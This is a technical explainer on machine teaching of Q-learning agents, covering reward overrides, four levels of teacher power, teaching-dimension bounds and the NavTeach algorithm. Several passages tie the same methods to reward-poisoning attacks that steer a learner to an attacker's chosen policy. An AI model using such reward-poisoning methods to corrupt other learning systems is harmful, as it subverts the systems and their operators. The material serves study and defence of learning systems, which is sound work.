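# Machine teaching of reinforcement-learning agents: steering a learner to a chosen policy

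## The learner, the teacher and the teaching protocol

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program takes an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its later choices to collect higher scores. In machine teaching, somebody who already knows what the program should end up doing designs its training data to get it there. When the two are combined, a teacher stands between a reinforcement-learning program (the learner) and its surroundings (the environment), and alters what the learner experiences until it adopts a rule of behaviour that the teacher chose beforehand. The teacher may be an engineer trying to train a robot quickly or an intruder trying to make it behave badly. The mathematics is nearly the same in both cases, and much of the theory appeared in papers about attacks.

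### The learner

The usual model of the environment is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving to each next state after that action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Here the process runs in episodes. In each episode, the learner begins in a randomly drawn start state and takes a fixed number of steps.

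A cleaning robot with two rooms is a small example. The states are the kitchen and the hall, and the actions are "stay" and "move". A policy is a rule that gives one action for each state, such as "move when in the kitchen, stay when in the hall". Comparing policies requires a single score for a whole stream of rewards. The usual score is the return, which is the first reward, plus the second times γ, plus the third times γ², and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. In an example from Murphy's (2024) book-length survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

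Q-learning is a method for finding the optimal policy when the learner does not know the transition probabilities. The learner keeps a Q-table, with a row for each state and a column for each action. Each entry is an estimate of the return from taking that action in that state and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the robot's table looks like this:

| | stay | move |
|---|---|---|
| kitchen | 2 | 3 |
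| hall | 4 | 1 |

The learner's current policy is the highest entry in each row: move when in the kitchen, stay when in the hall. Every step it takes yields one experience, which consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. The learner then changes a single entry of the table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × (highest entry in the row for s′) ]

The term in square brackets is the estimate from this one experience, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate.

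Suppose α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the robot moves from the kitchen to the hall for a reward of 1. The highest entry in the hall's row is 4, so the bracket equals 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The entry for moving out of the kitchen rises from 3 to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4.6 = 3.8, but the robot's policy stays the same.

A learner that always took its top-rated action might never find out that another one was better, so most Q-learners explore. With a small probability ε, the exploration rate, the learner takes some action other than the one it rates highest. In the textbook form, which Murphy gives, ε is instead the chance of picking at random from all the actions, including the top-rated one. With four actions and a textbook rate of 0.2, the learner departs from its top choice on 15% of steps.

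Without a teacher, such a learner learns slowly. Murphy gives the example of a corridor of three states in which the only useful reward, worth 1, lies beyond the far end. All entries start at zero, γ is 0.9 and α is 1. After the first episode, only the last state has a positive entry. The middle state's entry becomes 0.9 in the second episode and the first state's becomes 0.81 in the third, so the effect of the reward spreads back one state per episode. Q-learning with a table provably converges to the right values if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, but this guarantee applies only in the long run.

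Q-learning can use experience from any source, including old logs or the behaviour of another system, because the update doesn't depend on where the four items came from. A teacher can therefore influence the learner by changing its experience. In the example of the robot's step from the kitchen to the hall, if the teacher replaces the reward of 1 with −5 before the learner updates, the bracket becomes −5 + 3.6 = −1.4, and the new entry is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1.4) = 0.8. That is below the 2 for staying, so changing this one number switches the learner's policy in the kitchen from "move" to "stay".

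### Where machine teaching came from

Machine teaching is older than its use on reinforcement learners, and it is easiest to see in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of finding a threshold between 0 and 1, where numbers at or above the threshold are labelled "positive" and numbers below it "negative". A learner that receives random examples needs about 1,000 of them to locate the threshold to within 0.001. A learner that chooses which numbers to ask about can halve the remaining interval each time, so it needs about 10 questions. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only 2 examples, one just below it and one just above, whatever the precision.

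A teacher who already knows the answer must often teach it through data because there is no way to write it directly into the learner. Zhu and colleagues give the examples of a geologist who knows how to sort rocks but can only pass this on by showing students well-chosen samples, and a spammer who can only influence a spam filter through the emails it trains on. They compare teaching to sending a coded message, which the teacher writes as training data and the learning algorithm decodes.

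The comparison also shows why a teacher needs to know the learner's algorithm. Suppose the teacher wants to teach a straight line through the origin with slope 1. Ordinary least squares can learn it from a single point on the line, such as x = 1 and y = 1. Ridge regression, a variant that shrinks its estimates towards zero, would learn too flat a slope from that point. If the shrinkage weight is 1, the teacher has to show y = 2 instead, which is off the line, for the learner to get a slope of exactly 1. If the teacher is wrong about the weight and it is actually 2, the same point produces a slope of two thirds. Similarly, the right reward override in reinforcement learning depends on how the learner will use it, and it need not match the true reward.

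The standard measure of teaching effort, the teaching dimension, comes from *On the Complexity of Teaching*, a 1992 technical report by Goldman and Kearns whose journal version appeared in 1995. Given a class of yes-or-no rules, a teaching sequence for one rule is a list of labelled examples that fits that rule and no other in the class. Each rule has a shortest teaching sequence, and the teaching dimension of the class is the length of the longest of these. Shinohara and Miyano independently developed much the same framework.

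The teaching dimension is set by the rule that needs the most examples, so a single rule can raise it greatly. In one of their examples, there are 100 objects and 101 rules. One rule labels every object positive, and each of the others labels a different single object negative. To teach the all-positive rule, the teacher must show all 100 objects, because each positive label eliminates only one other rule. Any other rule takes one example, its negative object. The teaching dimension is therefore 100, but it would be 1 without the all-positive rule.

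Goldman and Kearns also required a teaching sequence to work on every learner whose conclusions fit the examples. Without this requirement, the teacher and learner could agree on a code in advance, such as using the seventh object to stand for the seventh rule, which would make the measure meaningless.

In a Markov decision process, what the teacher can show next depends on the learner's current state, a constraint that doesn't apply to a list of examples. Walsh and Goschin, in *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (2012), extended the teaching dimension to this setting for a teacher who demonstrates. They pointed out that an excellent performer can be a poor teacher. For example, a near-optimal billiards player sets up easy shots, so someone who only watches never sees a hard one. Their teacher chooses demonstrations for their value to the learner, and conveys a model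 of how the environment works rather than a policy.

Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2021) gave the first systematic theory of teaching through rewards in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*. They had in mind cases where the teacher cannot do the task in the learner's place. A dog trainer does not show the dog how to pick up a ball, but can give it treats at the right moments. Similarly, the user of a virtual assistant can more easily tell it that it did well than show it how to do the job.

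### The protocol

Teaching involves an environment, a learner with a starting Q-table Q₀, and a teacher with a target policy π†, which assigns one action to each state. The target need not be the best policy for the environment. The protocol of Zhang and colleagues works as follows.

1. At the start of each episode the environment draws a start state. The teacher may replace it with another.
2. The learner picks an action, using its Q-table and its exploration rate. The teacher may replace the action.
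3. The environment produces a reward and a next state. The teacher may replace either of them, or both.
4. The learner updates its Q-table on the experience as it now stands.
5. Lines 2 to 4 repeat until the episode has run its fixed number of steps, H. Then a new episode begins at line 1.
6. As soon as the learner's policy equals the target, the teacher ends the training. Learning stops there, and the learner goes into use with that policy.

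An override is any replacement the teacher makes; the −5 in the kitchen was an override at line 3. The word "may" is important because different teachers have different powers.

The order of the lines also matters because the teacher sees the action before setting the reward, so it can raise the learner's rating of a desired action or lower its rating of an undesired one. It cannot directly change the rating of an action the learner did not take, because each update changes only one entry.

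The test in line 6 requires the learner's policy to match the target in every state, including states the learner will hardly ever visit. It doesn't require the values in the Q-table to be accurate, as long as the target action has the highest entry in its row. After the override in the kitchen, for example, the robot's 0.8 is a poor estimate of the value of moving to the hall, but the teacher only needs it to be less than 2.

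Zhang and colleagues place two conditions on the learner besides the exploration rule. First, an update must change only the entry for the state and action in the experience. Second, the table must be "controllable", meaning that for any state, action and next state, some reward puts the action first in its row, some reward puts it last, and some reward leaves its rank unchanged. Standard Q-learning meets both conditions, and so do UCB-H and UCB-B, two variants with proven bounds on how much experience they need. In the kitchen example, the new entry for moving is 3.3 + 0.5r. Any reward below −2.6 puts "move" last, and a reward of −0.6 leaves the entry at 3. A reward that leaves the rank unchanged is useful because it lets the teacher get through a step without disturbing anything it has already taught.

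Controllability is a strong assumption. If the teacher could only give rewards between 0 and 1, a single step would set the entry to a value between 3.3 and 3.8, so it could not bring the entry below 2.

The theory also assumes a white-box teacher, which knows the learner's current Q-table and its update rule. A dog trainer knows neither, so the everyday cases that motivate the theory fit it only loosely.

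### Four levels of teacher

Zhang and colleagues sort teachers into four grades by what they are allowed to override. Teachers in every grade can set the reward to any number, positive or negative, but the grades differ in how much control the teacher has over actions and states. The everyday examples in the table are only illustrations.

| Level | Action | Start state and next state | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
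| 1 | The teacher may replace it | Any state | An instructor at a driving simulator takes the wheel at will and cuts from any scene to any other |
| 2 | The learner's choice stands | Any state | The pupil keeps the wheel, but the instructor still chooses every scene |
| 3 | The learner's choice stands | Any state that the environment could have produced | A parent playing a board game lets the child choose each move but secretly decides how the dice fall |
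| 4 | The learner's choice stands | Whatever the environment produces | A dog trainer in a park controls the treats and nothing else |

At Level 1, the teacher can invent every part of an experience, so Zhang and colleagues call the learner a "puppet". A Level 2 teacher can still invent states, but the learner chooses its own actions, which they call "free will". The teacher therefore has to wait for an action before rewarding or punishing it.

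A Level 3 teacher can choose any start state that has a positive probability of being one in the environment, and any next state that has a positive probability given the current state and action, however small those probabilities are. For example, if moving from the kitchen has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to the hall, a Level 3 teacher can make it happen every time, while a Level 4 teacher needs a thousand tries on average.

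In practice the level depends mostly on where the training takes place. Software that generates the learner's entire environment can present any state. A physical robot cannot jump from one room to another, so its teacher is at Level 3 at best, and more often at Level 4.

A teacher at each level can do everything a teacher at the next level can, so the minimum number of teaching steps never falls as the level number rises. In the worst case, a Level 1 teacher needs one step per state, while at Levels 3 and 4 the number of steps can grow exponentially with the distance to the farthest state.

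### Counting the steps

Two definitions make "how long does teaching take?" precise. The first concerns one case, which means one environment M, one learner L with its starting table Q₀, and one target π†. The expected teaching length is the smallest average number of steps in which any teacher of the given level can bring the learner to the target:

METaL(M, L, Q₀, π†) = min E[T], subject to π_T = π†

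Here T is the number of steps taken, and π_T is the learner's policy after T steps. METaL stands for "minimum expected teaching length". The average is over randomness in the environment's transitions and the learner's exploration.

Suppose the robot never explores, "stay" always keeps it in its current room, "move" always takes it to the other room, and every episode starts in the hall and lasts at least three steps. If the target policy is "move when in the kitchen, stay when in the hall", the original table already produces it, so the expected teaching length is zero.

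Now suppose the target is "stay" in both rooms, and only the kitchen's row is wrong. A Level 1 or Level 2 teacher starts the episode in the kitchen and finishes in one step. A Level 4 teacher has to start with the robot in the hall, and the robot's table ranks "stay" highest there. The teacher first punishes "stay" until "move" ranks highest in the hall's row, which takes one step if the punishment is large enough. On the second step, the robot moves to the kitchen, and the teacher punishes that action even harder so that "stay" ranks highest in the hall's row again. On the third step, the teacher punishes "move" in the kitchen. Teaching takes three steps, two of which are spent getting the robot to the kitchen.

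The expected teaching length depends on accidents such as a lucky starting table. For a measure without them Zhang and colleagues follow the pattern of Goldman and Kearns and take the worst case:

TDim = max METaL(M, L, Q₀, π†), over all targets π†, all starting tables Q₀ and all environments M in a given family

The learner's teaching dimension is the number of steps that the best teacher needs, on average, with the least favourable environment, starting table and target. A family usually consists of all environments with the same number of states and actions and, at Levels 3 and 4, the same episode length and distance to the farthest state.

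As with the 100 objects, the teaching dimension can be far from typical. A high value shows that some case is hard, but a particular robot in a particular building may be much easier to teach. The definition used here also assumes that the teacher knows more about the learner than the older definition does. Goldman and Kearns required the teaching sequence to work on any consistent learner, whereas here the teacher fits each override to one learner whose table it can read.

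### Demonstration, shaping and poisoning

Three neighbouring subjects share vocabulary with reward-based teaching, and results do not always carry over from one to another.

In teaching by demonstration, the teacher performs the task, and the learner either copies the behaviour or infers what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. In the second case, called inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers a reward function and then works out a policy from it. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, extend this approach to other kinds of feedback, such as comparisons between two courses of action, corrections and emergency stops. They found that demonstrations narrow down the reward function most when the teacher can give only five pieces of feedback, and that comparisons do so when there is no limit. They also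 showed that even unlimited feedback in one environment can be consistent with more than one reward function. They list teaching by reinforcement as a separate line of work because it does not involve inferring rewards. The teacher in the protocol above only needs the right action to rank highest in each row, whatever the learner would conclude about the purpose of the task.

Where demonstration is available, it is faster than teaching through rewards. A good demonstration passes through the important states, while a teacher using rewards has to steer the learner to each one first, as with the robot in the hall. The learner also sees the right action immediately, without having to try the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore rank the methods by how much experience they require, with unaided reinforcement learning needing the most and demonstration the least. The ranking is rough because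 the bounds behind it are for different goals. Their own bounds are for matching the target policy exactly, while those they cite for unaided learning, and for demonstration that follows the environment's rules, are for learning a policy whose return is close to the best.

"Reward shaping" is the term most likely to cause confusion, because it has a broad and a narrow sense. Broadly, it covers any change to a learner's rewards that is meant to speed up its learning, and in that sense Zhang and colleagues describe their Level 4 results as an analysis of "optimal reward shaping". The narrow sense is potential-based shaping, from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

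F(s, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the kitchen has a potential of 0 and the hall has a potential of 10, with γ at 0.9, moving to the hall earns a bonus of 9 and moving back brings a penalty of 10. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9, and a round trip gains nothing. Along any path, the discounted bonuses cancel except for the terms from the potentials of the first and last states. The last state's term shrinks toward zero over a long run, or is set to zero where an episode ends. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best. A flat bonus of 9 for each arrival in the hall, with no penalty for leaving, would not cancel, and a learner could do well by walking back and forth.

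Ng and colleagues also proved the converse. Any other kind of change to the rewards, except rescaling them all by a positive factor, can make the learner's best policy a bad one for the original task, unless one knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later characterised all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

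Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that a learner that receives potential-based shaping bonuses makes the same updates throughout as one that receives none but starts with the potentials already added to its Q-table. Like a better initial guess, this shaping can speed up learning of the optimal policy, but it cannot make a different policy optimal. A teacher with a different target must use bonuses outside the family that Ng and colleagues proved to preserve the optimal policy. The bonus for a given move also stays the same regardless of the learner's current Q-values, whereas the teacher in the protocol reads the Q-table before every override.

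Poisoning differs from teaching only in its aim. The attacker alters training data so that the victim learns what the attacker wants. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a special case of machine teaching and write it as the same optimisation problem, in which the attacker trades closeness to the target against the size of the changes. An attacker usually wants changes small enough to escape notice, while a helpful teacher may send very large rewards if this saves time.

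Neither the protocol nor the definition of teaching length refers to the teacher's motive. A lower bound on the number of steps a Level 4 teacher needs therefore also applies to an attacker who controls only the rewards, and an efficient teaching algorithm is also an efficient attack. The learner cannot tell a teacher from an attacker. It is both teachable and open to attack because it treats each experience as a fair report of the environment and updates on it.

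## Choosing rewards that teach one state

To teach the target action in a single state, a teacher has to choose the reward in the experience the learner is about to use. The teacher can solve the Q-learning update for the reward that produces the Q-table entry it wants.

### Promoting, demoting and maintaining an action

Suppose the learner has just taken action a in state s, and V′ is the highest entry in the row for the next state. The update replaces the entry Q(s, a) with

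(1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γV′)

If the teacher wants the new entry to equal some number q, it needs the reward

r = [q − (1 − α) × Q(s, a)] / α − γV′

The algorithms of Zhang and colleagues use three choices of q. To promote the action, the teacher sets q above the highest of the other entries in the row by a margin, a small positive number that prevents ties. To demote it, the teacher sets q below the lowest of the other entries by a margin. To maintain it, the teacher sets q to the current entry, and the formula simplifies to r = Q(s, a) − γV′.

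For an example, give the cleaning robot a third action, "dock", and suppose the kitchen's row looks like this:

| | stay | move | dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The target action is "dock", the learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, the highest entry in the next state's row is 1, and the margin is 0.1. If the robot docks, the teacher has to lift that entry from 0.2 to 1.1. The reward is (1.1 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. (It equals the new entry only by coincidence.)

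A reward of 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 keeps the entry for "dock" at 0.2. A reward of zero would raise the entry to 0.55, because the update also counts the value of the next state.

For the same reason, the sign of a reward does not show whether it promotes or demotes an action. If the next state's highest entry were 10 instead of 1, the promotion reward for "dock" would be 2 − 9 = −7. The pseudocode of Zhang and colleagues requires promotion rewards to be at least zero and demotion rewards to be at most zero, but the formula does not always give rewards with those signs, so the teacher must be able to use either sign.

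### Controllability and the size of the rewards

All this relies on controllability, the assumption that suitable rewards for all three purposes always exist. The assumption holds in standard Q-learning if α is above zero and the teacher may give any reward. Each extra unit of reward raises the new entry by α, so the teacher can move the entry to any number.

The learning rate and the discount factor do not affect how many steps an optimal teacher needs. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for Q-learners that explore in the same way and start with their actions ranked in the same order. For any reward given to one learner, the teacher can find a reward for the other that gives the action the same rank. The teacher can therefore keep the two learners' rankings identical throughout, so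 both reach the target at the same step.

The learning rate affects the size of the rewards. An equivalent form of the formula is the maintaining reward plus (q − Q(s, a)) / α, where the added term is the change needed in the entry divided by the learning rate. Promoting "dock" means raising its entry by 0.9. With α at 0.5 the reward is −0.7 + 1.8 = 1.1, and with α at 0.01 it is −0.7 + 90 = 89.3.

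Some learners become harder to move as they gain experience. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) introduces one such learner, UCB-H, designed for environments with rewards between 0 and 1. Its learning rate is (H + 1) / (H + t), where H is the episode length and t counts how often the learner has taken that action in that state at that point in the episode. With ten-step episodes, the rate falls from 1 on the first try to 0.1 on the hundredth. On that hundredth try, moving an entry by 0.9 takes 9 units on top of the maintaining reward, far outside the environment's range. The teacher also has to subtract the bonus that UCB-H adds for rarely tried actions.

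The required rewards therefore have no upper bound, and they may look nothing like the environment's own. They depend on the values in the learner's table at that moment, not on how useful docking is. Even a helpful teacher may have to give a reward of −0.7 for a correct action to keep that action's table entry unchanged.

People find such rewards hard to judge. Chuang and colleagues recruited 791 online participants to train simulated dogs to walk to a door from any of four tiles. Participants set each reward on a slider from −1 to 1 and had at most 40 steps per dog. The Q-learning dogs all had a learning rate of 0.9. Participants succeeded with about half of those with a discount factor of 0, but with fewer than a quarter of those with a discount factor of 0.9. An optimal teacher with unlimited rewards would need 11 steps on average for either kind. When the discount factor is 0, the term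 for the next state disappears from the formula, so the teacher only has to think about one row of the Q-table.

The slider probably explains part of the difference, since a reward of −1 can be too weak to demote an action that leads to a highly rated state. All the success rates are also likely to be too low. Chuang and colleagues excluded 203 dogs that participants had trained in fewer than 11 steps, but 11 is only an average, so some of those quick successes may have been genuine.

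Even with unlimited rewards, a teacher may be unable to control a learner that does not keep a separate entry for each action. If the learner computes its values from features that several actions share, a reward for one action shifts the values of others, and actions with identical features always receive the same value. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied environments where rewards and transitions are linear in such features. They found that, for some target policies, an attacker can succeed against a standard learner only if the total change to the rewards grows in proportion to the length of training.

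### Level 1: one visit per state

A Level 1 teacher can replace the learner's action, so it only needs to promote. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues first lists the states where the target action does not already have the highest entry, including ties. The teacher puts the learner in one of these states, replaces whatever action it picks with the target action, gives the promotion reward, and chooses another state on the list as the next state. In the kitchen, the robot picks "stay", the teacher changes this to "dock" and gives 1.1, and the kitchen needs no more teaching.

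This takes one visit for each state on the list. Later visits to other states do not change the kitchen's row, because each update changes a single entry. No teacher can do better, since a row where the wrong action has the highest value stays wrong until the learner updates an entry in it. In the worst case every state starts out wrong, so the teaching dimension is S, the number of states, regardless of the number of actions.

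### Level 2: waiting for the learner's choice

A Level 2 teacher can still put the learner in any state but has to accept the action it picks. If the robot never explores, it will pick "stay" in the kitchen, and the teacher has no way to raise the entry for "dock". It can only push down the actions above it, one per visit:

| | stay | move | dock | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
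| After visit 1, when the robot stays | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.7 |
| After visit 2, when the robot moves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | −1.5 |

On the first visit the teacher wants the new entry to be 0.1, just below the lowest of the other entries, so the reward is (0.1 − 0.5) / 0.5 − 0.9 = −1.7. The teacher then returns the robot to the kitchen. The highest entry there is still the 1.0 for "stay" when the update is made, so the next state's value is 1, as before. On the second visit the reward is (0.0 − 0.3) / 0.5 − 0.9 = −1.5, and the teacher sends the robot to another room with a highest entry of 1. The robot's policy in the kitchen is now "dock", although the robot has never tried that action and the entry for "dock" has not changed.

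The second punishment is harsher than it needs to be, because "move" only has to fall below "dock", not below "stay" as well. Taking "move" down to 0.1 instead of 0.0 would require a reward of −1.3. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, describe an attacker that calculates what the entry would become under the environment's own reward, then adds or subtracts only what it needs to put the target action and its rivals in the right order.

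An exploring learner makes the number of visits random. Let A be the number of actions, n the number ranked above the target, and T(n) the expected number of visits still needed. As in the protocol, the learner takes its top-rated action with probability 1 − ε and each of the others with probability ε/(A − 1). A visit can go in three ways:

- The learner takes one of the n actions above the target, with probability 1 − ε + (n − 1)ε/(A − 1). The teacher demotes it, and n − 1 are left.
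- The learner takes the target action, with probability ε/(A − 1). The teacher promotes it and is finished with the state.
- The learner takes an action that is already below the target, with probability (A − 1 − n)ε/(A − 1). The teacher keeps it there, and the visit is wasted.

Write w(n) for the probability of a wasted visit. With one more action below the target it would be w(n − 1) = (A − n)ε/(A − 1), and the probability of a demotion is exactly 1 − w(n − 1). The expected number of visits is therefore

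T(n) = 1 + [1 − w(n − 1)] × T(n − 1) + w(n) × T(n)

Moving the last term to the left gives

[1 − w(n)] × T(n) = 1 + [1 − w(n − 1)] × T(n − 1)

The two sides have the same form, so the quantity [1 − w(n)] × T(n) goes up by 1 whenever n goes up by 1. It is 0 when n is 0, because no teaching is needed, and so it always equals n. Dividing by 1 − w(n) gives the solution:

T(n) = n / (1 − ε(A − 1 − n)/(A − 1))

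With five actions, the expected number of visits is as follows:

| Actions above the target | ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.18 | 1.60 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.22 | 2.67 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.16 | 3.43 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the worst case, the target action starts at the bottom of its row, with n = A − 1. No actions are below it, so w(n) is zero and the exploration rate drops out of the formula, leaving A − 1 visits. Exploration can end the teaching early if the learner happens to take the target action, but it wastes a visit if the learner returns to an action the teacher has already demoted. These two effects cancel when the target starts at the bottom. If it starts higher up, the learner can also waste visits on actions that were already below it, so exploration makes teaching slower.

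The kitchen example shows the cancellation. With ε at 0.2, the robot has a 10% chance of docking on the first visit, which finishes the teaching. Otherwise, one action remains above "dock" and one below it. Each further visit then succeeds with probability 0.9, so the teacher needs 1/0.9 more visits on average. The expected total is 1 + 0.9 × (1/0.9) = 2 visits, the same as for a robot that never explores, but teaching takes more than two visits 9% of the time.

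Since a Level 2 teacher can move the learner freely between states, the worst-case total is S(A − 1) steps. With 100 states and five actions, that is 400 steps, compared with 100 for a Level 1 teacher. Most starting tables require fewer steps. If the target action begins in second place in every row and ε is 0.2, the expected total is about 118. When there are only two actions, the two levels have the same teaching dimension, because demoting the wrong action works as well as promoting the right one.

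Removing wrong actions one at a time also works with milder rewards on a simpler learner. In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024) have the teacher design a new reward function each round to suit the learner's current policy, within limits such as a maximum size or a form that people can interpret. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives a proof for a learner that starts by choosing at random among all A actions. Each round's rewards eliminate the worst remaining action, and the learner reaches the target within A rounds. Bounded rewards are enough because this learner follows only the latest rewards, so the teacher has no old estimates to overcome. A round is also a bigger intervention than a visit, since it sets the rewards for every action in every state.

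### A learner that updates one step late

SARSA is a close relative of Q-learning, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Its update uses the entry for the action the learner takes in the next state, rather than the highest entry in that state's row. The learner must therefore pick its next action before it can update on the last one.

This delay matters when the teacher keeps the learner in the same state. Suppose the robot in the kitchen is a SARSA learner that never explores. It stays, and the teacher punishes it. The robot picks its next action while its table still gives "stay" 1.0, so it chooses to stay again before the entry falls to 0.1. On the third visit it moves and is punished, and on the fourth it moves again before the update takes effect. Teaching "dock" has taken four visits instead of two. In general, each of the A − 1 demotions can take two visits,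 and Zhang and colleagues prove that a SARSA learner needs at most 2A − 2 visits on average, whatever its exploration rate.

The reward is also harder to calculate if the SARSA learner explores. The teacher sets the reward before the learner picks its next action, so the teacher does not yet know which entry the update will use. It can still promote or demote an action by allowing for the least favourable entry, but it cannot be sure to keep an entry's value unchanged.

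The wasted visits happen only when the learner is in the same state twice in a row. If there are at least two states, a Level 1 or Level 2 teacher can alternate between them, so that the update for the kitchen takes effect while the robot is in the hall. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the teaching dimension at these levels then rises by only one step, which the learner needs to update on the final reward. Teachers at Levels 3 and 4 cannot always alternate states, but the delay at most doubles their teaching dimension.

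## Bringing the learner to every state that must be taught

At Levels 3 and 4, the learner has to reach each state by choosing its own actions and following transitions the environment allows. The teacher can steer those choices only by changing the Q-table rows of the states along the way, and it may have already finished teaching some of those states.

Suppose the cleaning robot now works in four rooms, each with a blue door and a green door. The layout is adapted from an example by Zhang and colleagues:

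| Room | The blue door leads to | The green door leads to |
|---|---|---|
| hall | study | kitchen |
| kitchen | pantry | hall |
| study | kitchen | hall |
| pantry | pantry | hall |

Every episode starts in the hall, and the target policy is "always take the green door". A robot that follows this policy goes back and forth between the hall and the kitchen. If the teacher first teaches the robot to take the green door in those two rooms, a robot that never explores will not enter the study or the pantry again. The only way into the pantry from another room is the kitchen's blue door, so the teacher would have to undo what it taught in the kitchen to get the robot there.

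### The NavTeach algorithm

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem with an algorithm they call NavTeach, short for "navigation-then-teach". It works as follows.

1. The teacher draws a map of the environment, with an arrow from one state to another wherever some action has a positive probability of leading there.
2. From the start state, the teacher builds a breadth-first tree. It adds every state one step away, then every new state two steps away, and so on. Each state hangs from a single parent, and its path from the start is as short as possible.
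3. The teacher lists the states by a post-order depth-first traversal, which means going down one branch at a time and listing a state only after everything below it.
4. For each state on the list, the teacher first teaches a temporary navigation policy. In every state on the path, the action that leads to the next state on the path has to rank highest.
5. Whenever the learner arrives at the state at the end of the path, the teacher works on the target action there, promoting it or demoting its rivals.
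6. In all other states, the teacher gives the "maintain" reward.

In the example, the kitchen and the study hang from the hall, and the pantry hangs from the kitchen. The order is therefore pantry, kitchen, study, hall. Suppose the robot never explores, ranks the blue door first in every room, and has an episode long enough for the whole lesson:

| Step | Room being taught | The robot's move | Reward | Effect |
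|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pantry | hall, blue, to study | demote | hall switches to green |
| 2 | pantry | study, blue, to kitchen | maintain | |
| 3 | pantry | kitchen, blue, to pantry | promote | kitchen stays blue |
| 4 | pantry | pantry, blue, to pantry | demote | pantry switches to green: finished |
| 5 | kitchen | pantry, green, to hall | maintain | |
| 6 | kitchen | hall, green, to kitchen | promote | hall stays green |
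| 7 | kitchen | kitchen, blue, to pantry | demote | kitchen switches to green: finished |
| 8 | study | pantry, green, to hall | maintain | |
| 9 | study | hall, green, to kitchen | demote | hall switches to blue |
| 10 | study | kitchen, green, to hall | maintain | |
| 11 | study | hall, blue, to study | promote | hall stays blue |
| 12 | study | study, blue, to kitchen | demote | study switches to green: finished |
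| 13 | hall | kitchen, green, to hall | maintain | |
| 14 | hall | hall, blue, to study | demote | hall switches to green: finished |

The hall's row changes three times. It already matches the target at step 1, but the teacher undoes the match at step 9 because the learner has to go through the blue door to reach the study. This does no harm because the teacher teaches the hall last.

The same reasoning applies to any tree. The path to a state runs only through the states above it, and the traversal lists every state before the ones above it, so while the teacher is working on a state, all the rows it uses for navigation are unfinished. The learner may pass through finished states, as the robot does at steps 5, 8, 10 and 13, but the maintain reward protects them.

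The traversal order also saves work by completing each branch before starting the next, so the teacher has to teach each arrow of the tree only once. In the hall, the robot's row points to the kitchen until that branch is finished, then to the study, and never needs to point to the kitchen again for navigation. The Fast Adaptive Attack, a method for attackers with limited rewards, uses a similar navigation idea.

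### How exploration and chance multiply the steps

The robot in the example always took its top-rated action, and each door always led to the same room. If the learner explores, its probability of following a d-step path without a mistake is (1 − ε)^d, so it needs (1/(1 − ε))^d attempts on average. In the worst case, a wrong turn wastes the rest of the episode, so each attempt takes H steps.

A row takes at most A − 1 visits on average, as at Level 2. The tree has S − 1 arrows to teach, and there are S target actions. No path is longer than D, so the expected total is at most

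(2S − 1) × (A − 1) × H × (1/(1 − ε))^D

In the usual notation, which drops constant factors, the Level 3 teaching dimension is at most

O( S A H (1/(1 − ε))^D )

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the episode length and ε the exploration rate. D is the diameter, the number of steps on the shortest path from a start state to the state hardest to reach. In the four rooms, D is 2.

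At Level 4, the environment draws the next state. Let p_min be the smallest transition probability in the environment that is not zero. Each step along the path then succeeds with probability at least (1 − ε) × p_min, and the bound becomes

O( S A H (1/((1 − ε) p_min))^D )

The last factor in each formula depends heavily on the diameter:

| Diameter | Level 3, ε = 0.1 | Level 3, ε = 0.2 | Level 4, ε = 0, p_min = 0.5 | Level 4, ε = 0.1, p_min = 0.5 |
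|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 32 | 54 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 9.3 | about 1,000 | about 2,900 |
| 20 | 8.2 | 87 | about 1 million | about 8.6 million |

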